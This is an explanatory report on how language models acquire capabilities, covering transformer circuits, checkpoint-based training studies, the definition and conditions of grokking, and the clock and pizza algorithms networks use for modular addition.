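# Grokking and in-context learning as mechanistic accounts of how language models acquire capabilities

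## How language models are trained and how their circuits are studied

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers choose the network's layout, training text and training algorithm, but they do not directly specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This leaves open what changes inside a model when it gains an ability, such as adding numbers or continuing a pattern, and whether the change happens suddenly or builds up unseen over a long time.

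Much of the detailed evidence comes from two phenomena, grokking and in-context learning. Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has memorised its training data. It happens as the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change over thousands of training steps. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The weights stay fixed during this process, although the machinery for it must have formed at some point in training.

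### Training

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the obvious next token in the unfinished sentence "Tess Orlo sang and we clapped for Tess" is "Orlo". The name is invented, so a model is unlikely to have stored it, and the only good reason to predict "Orlo" is that it followed "Tess" earlier in the sentence.

The *loss* measures how poor a prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 0.01 for "Orlo" gives a loss of about 4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and certainty gives zero. Training averages this over a large batch of text, works out for each weight how the average would shift if that weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient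 descent. Most training runs add *weight decay*, a pressure that shrinks the weights at every step. In its simplest form the update for a weight w is

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the loss, η sets the size of the step and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss drifts towards zero. Between two sets of weights that fit the data equally well, the decay favours the smaller.

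A network can reach a low loss on its training data with a memorising solution, which stores the examples, or a generalising solution, which computes the rule behind them. The two can look identical on the training examples, so researchers test the network on examples held out of training.

How much this test reveals depends on how often training repeats its data. A typical grokking experiment uses a few thousand examples, such as part of an addition table, and often goes over them thousands of times. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, repeats its data far less. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of research models on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 334 billion, so training ended before completing a single pass. They trained a second set of models on a copy of the corpus with near-duplicates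 removed. That copy held 207 billion tokens, so training made about one and a half passes, and they found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores.

The newer Olmo 3 models are also pretrained in roughly a single pass. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix of about 6 trillion, though the recipe upsamples higher-quality text, so some documents can occur more than once. Because most pretraining text is new to the model, its training loss is already close to a test on unseen text. This makes much less likely the wide gap between training and held-out performance that makes grokking visible in small experiments. Barez and colleagues list dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes among the differences between grokking experiments and large-scale pretraining, and note that no study has yet shown that the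 quantitative results of the former carry over to the latter.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. The description that circuit researchers mostly use comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. That vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, a running sum that the network keeps at every position in the text. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. After L layers the stream holds

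h_L = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L

where h_0 is the embedding. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the result is a sum, researchers can take it apart again and ask how much each component contributed. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128. Different heads can thus write to different parts of the stream without disturbing one another, and what a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it.

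An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. It does two separable things. From the residual stream it computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position up to and including the current one, and the match between query and key fixes how much attention each position gets:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the head, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then transforms what it finds at the positions it attends to and copies the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues study the rule for where a head attends separately from the rule for what it copies. In the running example, a useful head at the second "Tess" would put most of its attention on "Orlo" and copy that token's identity forward.

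Each layer has an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) after its attention heads. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It works on each position separately, so it can only transform information that is already there. Researchers often find facts stored in MLPs, which are harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues analysed toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

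The model multiplies the last state of the stream by a final matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the corresponding probabilities, which makes it a convenient measure of how strongly a model prefers "Orlo" to some other name. A model with no layers, only an embedding and this final matrix, can only learn which token tends to follow which. It can learn to predict "Obama" after "Barack", an example Elhage and colleagues give, but not "Orlo" after "Tess".

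### How researchers establish a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a part of the model's computational graph, where the nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and the edges are the paths information takes between them. Completing "Tess Orlo sang and we clapped for Tess" with "Orlo" takes at least two nodes. The head at the second "Tess" can pick out "Orlo" only if a head in an earlier layer has marked the position of "Orlo" as coming after "Tess".

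The easiest evidence to gather for such a circuit is observational. A researcher runs the model on many sentences and records the activations, the values that its components compute. She can then plot where each head attends, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains why this evidence is not enough. An attention plot indicates where information may be flowing, but not whether the prediction depends on it, and a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

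*Ablation* goes further by disabling a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or with its average value. If the probability of "Orlo" collapses when one head is disabled, the model needed that head for this prediction. If the probability doesn't change, the head may still have contributed, since models often have redundant heads that can produce the same answer.

*Patching* is more precise. The researcher prepares a second sentence that differs in one respect, say "Tess Vane sang and we clapped for Tess", and runs the model on both. She then repeats the run on the "Orlo" sentence, but inserts the activation that one component had in the "Vane" run. Everything else proceeds as normal. The effect of the component S is

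effect(S) = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M could be the logit of "Orlo" minus the logit of "Vane". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that M is 5 in the original run. If replacing one head's output takes it down to −4, the model now prefers "Vane", and that head was carrying the name. If M only falls to 4.5, the name mostly travels by another route. Researchers can also patch a single connection between two components and leave the rest of their outputs alone, which is how they would test whether the later head in the example really depends on the earlier one. A large model has far too many connections for anyone to test one at a time, so some methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates are approximate and can miss interactions between components.

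These experiments test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers replace the activations everywhere outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. A published circuit is therefore best read as the main mechanism behind a behaviour, with other parts of the model also contributing.

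### Following a circuit through training

The techniques above apply to a model at one point in training. To find out when a circuit formed, researchers need *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They can test each checkpoint for both the circuit and the ability to see whether the two appear together.

A circuit that forms at the same time as an ability did not necessarily produce it, because many things change at once during training. Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head can specialise within the same window, so the same jump in performance would match all of them. Ablating a head in the finished model shows only that the finished model relies on that head. Testing whether the head's formation brought about the ability requires intervening in training. One design starts two or more continuations from the same checkpoint,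 changes a single factor and compares the results. Another suppresses the structure itself during training. When researchers did this to a syntactic attention pattern in masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, the grammatical ability that normally follows the pattern appeared later.

Comparing checkpoints is also difficult. Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing in a transformer ties the residual stream to a particular set of axes, so one could rotate it, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get the same behaviour. Two checkpoints can therefore represent the same thing along different directions, in which case a probe trained on one works less well on the other. An algorithm may also persist through training while different heads come to carry it out, so a circuit established at one checkpoint needs to be tested again at the next.

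People outside a laboratory can do none of this unless the laboratory releases its checkpoints. When Biderman and colleagues built Pythia, they complained that research on training dynamics relied overwhelmingly on non-public models or checkpoints. By their count, the OPT models came with as few as two checkpoints and BLOOM with eight. Pythia has 154 for each of its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All sizes saw their data in the same order, and a tool reconstructs the exact batch at any step, so researchers can also intervene on the data. In one case study, the team retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of a run with mostly feminine pronouns, and the models' scores on a targeted measure of gender bias fell.

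They also found an apparently abrupt change about 65,000 steps into training, or 45 per cent of the way through. Models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to show a correlation between their accuracy on a task and how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. Earlier checkpoints did not show this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it. Comparing checkpoints in this way shows only when the change happened and does not identify any circuit responsible for it.

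The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can observe about training. Pythia has ten extra checkpoints in the first 512 steps, then one every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads, which perform the "Tess Orlo" completion, formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first traced their development. If they formed over the same period in Pythia, only one regular checkpoint would fall within it, and a gradual change could easily look like a jump.

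Results from a single run may also be due to chance. Each run depends on a *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to give ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This gives some support to studies of a single run, but because of the exceptions, a surprising transition is still worth checking with a second seed.

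The other main public series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ettinger and colleagues released every checkpoint of Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data and code. These models are much closer to current practice than Pythia, but their training data changed between stages. After pretraining, the team switched to 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then to long documents. If an ability jumps at one of these switches, the timing may be due to the new data rather than to anything that had been developing in the network.

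Researchers can compare several series to check whether a pattern is specific to one training recipe. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which abilities emerge across OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and the LLM360 models, with about 20 checkpoints per model. That many checkpoints can show which ability comes first, but a circuit that forms within a few billion tokens would fall between two of them. For studying how circuits form, small models that a university group can afford to retrain may be more useful than large ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announced five such models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their intermediate checkpoints and training code.

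## What grokking is

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first observed grokking in models far smaller than the language models discussed in this report. In *Grokking*, they trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters to fill in missing entries in operation tables.

An operation table is laid out like a multiplication table, with a row for each a, a column for each b, and the answer in the cell where they meet. Most of the team's tables used arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 the way hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Division modulo 97 reverses multiplication, so 3/2 is 50 because 2 × 50 = 100, which wraps round to 3. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, since 0 cannot be a divisor. The researchers wrote each cell as an equation of five tokens and scored the model only on the answer. Each number was an arbitrary symbol,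 so nothing in the input indicated that 8 follows 7. They trained the model on a random share of the cells and held out the rest.

Trained on half of the division table, the network came close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. At the team's usual batch size of 512, a million steps means about 110,000 passes over the same 4,656 equations. The team deliberately chose this extreme example, trained without weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They named the effect after a word for deep understanding in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

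The delay depended heavily on the share of the table used for training. The team measured this on the 14,400-cell (120 × 120) table for combining permutations of five objects. At shares of around 25 to 30 per cent, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99 per cent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing five points multiplied it by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall, so the extra time came after the network had fitted them. Within a range of shares, using less training data greatly slowed the network but did not stop it reaching 100 per cent, whereas less data normally makes a network less accurate. With larger shares, training and held-out accuracy rose more closely together.

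In this setting, a perfect training score is very weak evidence that the network has learned the underlying operation. When Power and colleagues gave some of the training equations wrong answers, the network fitted those too, and up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on how well it generalised. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised the training set but did not generalise within the step budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

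### Two thresholds and a gap

To measure the delay, researchers choose a level a for training accuracy and a level b for held-out accuracy:

t_train = first step at which training accuracy ≥ a

t_test = first step at which held-out accuracy ≥ b

delay = t_test − t_train

A run groks if the delay is long compared with t_train and held-out accuracy was still poor at t_train. The second condition excludes a network that already has 97 per cent held-out accuracy when it finishes fitting its training data and then slowly improves to 99 per cent.

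Manir and Rupa (2026) give a clear example in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained a small MLP on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent at step 1,000. Held-out accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent for thousands of steps, then climbed sharply and passed 99 per cent at step 33,000. With both accuracy levels set at 99 per cent, t_train is 1,000 and the delay is 32,000 steps, 32 times as long as memorising took.

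The 20 per cent plateau in Manir and Rupa's experiment is well above chance, which is about 1 per cent with 97 possible answers, although they describe it as near chance. This is probably because their network adds the embeddings of the two numbers, which makes 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identical to it. About a fifth of the held-out sums appear in the training set with the numbers swapped, and a network that had only memorised the training set would get those right. "Poor" held-out accuracy therefore has to mean poor relative to what memorising alone would achieve.

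The choice of levels also matters. Held-out accuracy in this run settled at about 99.35 per cent, so with b at 99.5 per cent the same curve would count as a failure to grok. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that moving the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent can change the reported delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) set a at 99 and b at 98 per cent to avoid counting runs that stayed just above 98 for a long time as grokking. At high learning rates accuracy can move back and forth across the threshold, so *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires three consecutive evaluations at 98 per cent or more. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) instead fits an S-shaped function to each of the two accuracy curves and compares their halfway points.

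There is no agreed minimum for the delay. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), runs with one weight decay setting passed 99 per cent held-out accuracy at step 3,398 on average, and runs with twice that weight decay did so by about step 1,528. The paper counts only the slower group as grokking, using a cutoff chosen between the two groups after the results were known. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but another laboratory could choose a different cutoff.

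The delay also varies widely between seeds. Manir and Rupa ran the configuration above with five seeds. Four runs grokked, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within 400,000 steps. Their mean of 72,000 steps excludes the fifth run and is not close to any of the four delays.

### What grokking is not

Grokking requires held-out accuracy to lag behind training accuracy, not just to take a long time to improve. In ordinary slow learning, the two improve together and the delay is close to zero, however long training takes. The delay can also be zero when learning is fast. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a small network trained to report whether three particular bits out of twenty contained an odd number of ones. It reached 99 per cent accuracy on both training and held-out data within the first 100 steps. In the same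 study, a network trained on modular addition with plain gradient descent failed to fit even its training data within 20,000 steps, so there was no t_train from which to measure a delay.

Double descent is harder to separate from grokking. In double descent, held-out loss falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows or training continues, and the second fall typically starts around the point where the model can just fit its training data. In Power and colleagues' division run, held-out loss similarly rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. They still thought grokking might be a distinct phenomenon, because the second fall came long after the training loss had become very small and held-out accuracy never dipped. Both labels can apply to one run, since double descent describes the shape of the held-out loss curve and grokking describes the delay between fitting the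 training data and generalising.

Abrupt learning is a sudden drop in training loss after a plateau. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 output bits, each depending on three of the 16 input bits. The training loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit. During a grokking plateau, by contrast, the network already gets its training examples right. Power and colleagues drew the same distinction between grokking and an earlier "grok-like" curve, which they attributed to difficulty in optimisation.

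Studies of emergence with model scale compare separate models of different sizes. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models on a sequence-repetition task, with ten seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million succeeded. A plot of success against model size can look much like a grokking curve, but it does not show training time or whether any of the models memorised first.

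### Hard cases

Held-out accuracy can jump even when nothing sudden happens to the held-out loss. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one linear model to imitate another on random inputs, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a small cut-off. Both losses fall smoothly, but the held-out loss lags behind. Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1, late in training,

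held-out loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)²

With r at 0.1 the held-out loss is about twice the training loss, and with r at 0.9 it is about 380 times as large. The training loss therefore drops below the cut-off first. For a small cut-off and a learning rate η, the delay is approximately

ln(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The accuracy curves look like grokking, yet nothing in the model changes when the loss passes the cut-off. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artefact of how they defined accuracy.

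This still counts as grokking under the two-threshold definition, so a grokking curve alone cannot show that a network has switched from memorising to understanding a rule. That conclusion seems right anyway, because Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network.

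Some researchers prefer to define grokking by loss. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues do so in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) because training responds to the loss, and because the choice of accuracy metric can make the curve misleading on regression tasks. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) requires the held-out loss to stay well above a fixed level long after the training loss has become small, which is a stricter test than a late jump in accuracy. The paper proves that even linear regression with weight decay can meet this definition. Papers should ideally show both accuracy and loss, although the two curves together still do not establish what causes the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a network can have nearly learned the useful feature while leftover noise from irrelevant features still keeps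 its held-out accuracy low.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tested image networks on adversarial examples as well as ordinary held-out images. An adversarial example is an image with small changes chosen to make the network misclassify it. The researchers generated new ones from the test images throughout training. When they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 photographs, its accuracy on these examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps. By step 200,000 it nearly matched accuracy on ordinary test images, which had levelled off much earlier. They call this *delayed robustness* and regard it as a form of grokking. Robustness to AutoAttack, a stronger method of generating adversarial examples, also increased late in training.

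They link the late improvement to local complexity, which estimates how many of the network's nonlinearities (the boundaries where its response changes slope) lie close to the data. In most of their experiments, local complexity fell, rose and then fell again, and the second fall always began before the late improvement. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same association in an MLP trained on handwritten digits.

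Delayed robustness is real, but it is better not to call it grokking. The network had already generalised to new images from the same source, and only its performance on a harder test improved late. If late improvement on any test counted as grokking, almost every network would grok, because one can usually find a test on which it is still improving. The two effects also respond differently to weight decay. Raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness in a digit-classifying network, whereas more weight decay generally shortens the delay before generalisation in modular arithmetic, up to a point.

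"Always" is too strong even for delayed robustness. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from each batch, the late rise in robustness disappeared or came much later. They say nearly all high-performing networks use batch normalisation. One of their experiments does meet the stricter definition of grokking. They multiplied the initial weights of a small digit-classifying network by eight, and its accuracy on ordinary held-out digits rose long after it had fitted the training set.

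The definition cannot apply when there is only a loss plateau and no held-out set from the same task. A loss curve that stays flat and then drops is evidence of abrupt learning. Calling it grokking also requires evidence that, during the plateau, the model got training examples of the task right and new examples wrong. This matters most for language models, because they see most of their pretraining text only once. If a sudden improvement in such a model is called grokking without this evidence, readers may assume that the model had memorised the task during the plateau, when it may not have learned it yet.

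### When it appears and disappears

Grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. Kumar and colleagues describe a range in which the network has enough examples to generalise eventually, but not so many that training and held-out loss fall together. Manir and Rupa used 20 per cent of the data for training because larger shares remove the delay before generalisation.

Weight decay has a similar middle range. Manir and Rupa varied it for a four-layer MLP on modular addition, with three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps:

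| Weight decay | Seeds that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorised, never generalised |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |

These values do not apply to other set-ups. The transformer in the same study, which used a different optimiser, had its shortest delay at a weight decay of 5, which is 5,000 times the best value for the MLP. Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues produced their million-step delay without it, and Kumar and colleagues got a small network to grok modular arithmetic without it while the network's weights grew overall.

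Changing the initial scale of the weights can also induce or eliminate grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of algorithmic data where Power and colleagues had found it. Kumar and colleagues got a similar effect by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it.

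Whether a model groks also depends on its size. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes. The smallest could not fit the data. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Every seed memorised before generalising only above a still larger size. As the prime grew, and the table with it, the range of sizes that consistently grokked became narrower. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds.

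## The circuit behind grokked modular addition

Accuracy curves show when a network begins to get new examples right, but not what was happening inside it before that. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step. It soon reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and held-out accuracy rose to nearly the same level after around 10,000 steps. The team worked out the algorithm in the finished network, then went back through training to see when it had formed.

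### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Imagine the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a clock face, where p is the modulus. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the wrapping round takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. The numbers can also go round the circle in bigger strides. At frequency k, the number n sits at the angle w_k·n, where

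w_k = 2πk/p

The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle for each number, at a handful of frequencies. The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry (dropping the k for readability):

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the angle of the sum. To score a candidate answer c, the last part of the network turns back by the angle of c:

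cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store in its weights, so this step needs no further multiplication of inputs. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies the network uses.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. At k = 1, the number 3 sits at about 154 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 sits at about 257 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

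cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of about 51 degrees, which is the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven candidates, with equal weight on each frequency, are:

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
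| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads the runners-up, 0 and 2, by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. With k = 2 alone, the lead is also 0.38, but the runners-up are 4 and 5, while 0 and 2 score below zero. Each frequency therefore lowers the scores of the other's runners-up, and when the scores are added, the right answer leads by 2.00 − 0.40 = 1.60.

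The same thing happens for any prime modulus. Changing the frequency only reorders the numbers around the circle, so each frequency on its own gives a lead of 1 − cos(2π/p), which is about 0.0015 for p = 113. To give the right answer a lead of 10 logits from one frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, which takes large weights that weight decay penalizes. Nanda and colleagues show how further frequencies help. A wrong answer 8 away from the right one scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. An answer 16 away scores above 0.96 at both, so a third frequency is needed to lower its score. The network they studied used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

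The identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its attention weights by the content it copies. In two of the four heads, the attention weights rose and fell with a and b at a single frequency, and the copied content was mostly at the same frequency, so these heads computed the products. The other two heads mainly made the embeddings larger. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

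### The evidence for the circuit

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform splits any pattern over the 113 numbers into waves, here of 56 different frequencies. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of these, whereas one with no periodic structure would spread its strength over all 56. The later layers made significant use of only five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the map from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error under 0.55 per cent of the map's size. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits.

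The team then used ablations to check that the network relies on these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The loss was already tiny, so this drop matters mainly as a sign that the removed parts were noise. When they deleted only the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

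Four more networks trained from different seeds gave the same ablation results. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from seed to seed. The circuit can also form without grokking, since networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the table used the same algorithm but generalised straight away.

### Two progress measures and three phases

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two progress measures, quantities that they could compute throughout training:

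- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the circuit gets better at the task.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. A memorising solution spreads across all frequencies and hardly suffers from this, so the measure rises as the network's training answers come to depend on the circuit.

The two measures divide the run into three phases:

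| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 steps, the circuit grew while both the training loss and the held-out loss stayed flat. Held-out accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorising solution because the circuit could do the same job with smaller weights. When only the key frequencies were kept, accuracy improved earlier than it did for the full network. The network was already increasingly able to generalise, but the remaining memorisation outweighed the circuit on unseen pairs.

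This is strong evidence against the idea that the network finds the solution by random search. But the circuit was still improving while the memorised part disappeared, so the evidence does not show that it was complete before the jump. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where held-out loss begins to drop. All five seeds went through the same phases. They had all finished memorising by around step 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. A run without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed.

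Barez and colleagues call grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. They also point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. To compute restricted loss at step 3,000, for example, Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the network would be using at the end. They also tried a version of excluded loss that doesn't require this knowledge, by testing all 56 frequencies and taking the largest effect, and its curves looked broadly similar. That version still works only for this task, and none of their measures could predict when the jump would come, so they are a limited model for early warning in language models.

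### A second algorithm for the same task

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. They call the algorithm above the *clock*. They found another, the *pizza*, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be constant, which kept it from using attention to multiply.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but averages the embeddings of a and b instead of adding their angles. The average is a point inside the circle, halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. It doubles the midpoint's angle with the help of absolute values, using the approximation

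|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

An MLP can build an absolute value out of two neurons, so this avoids multiplying the inputs. The resulting score has an extra factor:

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor depends on how far apart a and b are. For example, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer modulo 7. With frequencies 1 and 2, the clock gives that answer a lead of 1.60 in both cases, while the pizza gives it the same 1.60 for 4 + 4 but only about 0.51 for 3 + 5. The pizza does worst on pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

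Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 59. In the constant-attention network, the logit of the right answer did depend on a − b. They kept one circle of the embedding at a time and compared each formula with the resulting logits. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. With a single circle, this network got 33 per cent of the sums right, failing at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A standard transformer with three circles got every sum right, as expected if it used the clock algorithm.

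They also trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. The more ordinary attention a network had, the more likely it was to learn the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of ordinary attention. All of these networks reached 100 per cent validation accuracy, so it was impossible to identify a network's algorithm from its behaviour alone. Fourier structure in the weights didn't distinguish the algorithms either, because both have it. The 75 per cent that the clock formula explained in a pizza network might have seemed a decent fit without a better formula for comparison.

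Many networks fitted neither description. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to full accuracy and tested their embeddings for circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some embeddings formed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left the algorithms behind these for future work. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had reported finding some version of their algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. The results may differ partly because Nanda and colleagues did not alter attention in their networks, and partly because Zhong and colleagues' test required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves.

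They ran the pizza algorithm's MLP on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP's computation as a form of numerical integration.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set whose members can be combined in pairs and in which every combination can be undone. The 120 permutations of five objects form another group, whose table Power and colleagues also used. The order in which permutations are combined matters, so they cannot be combined simply by adding angles.

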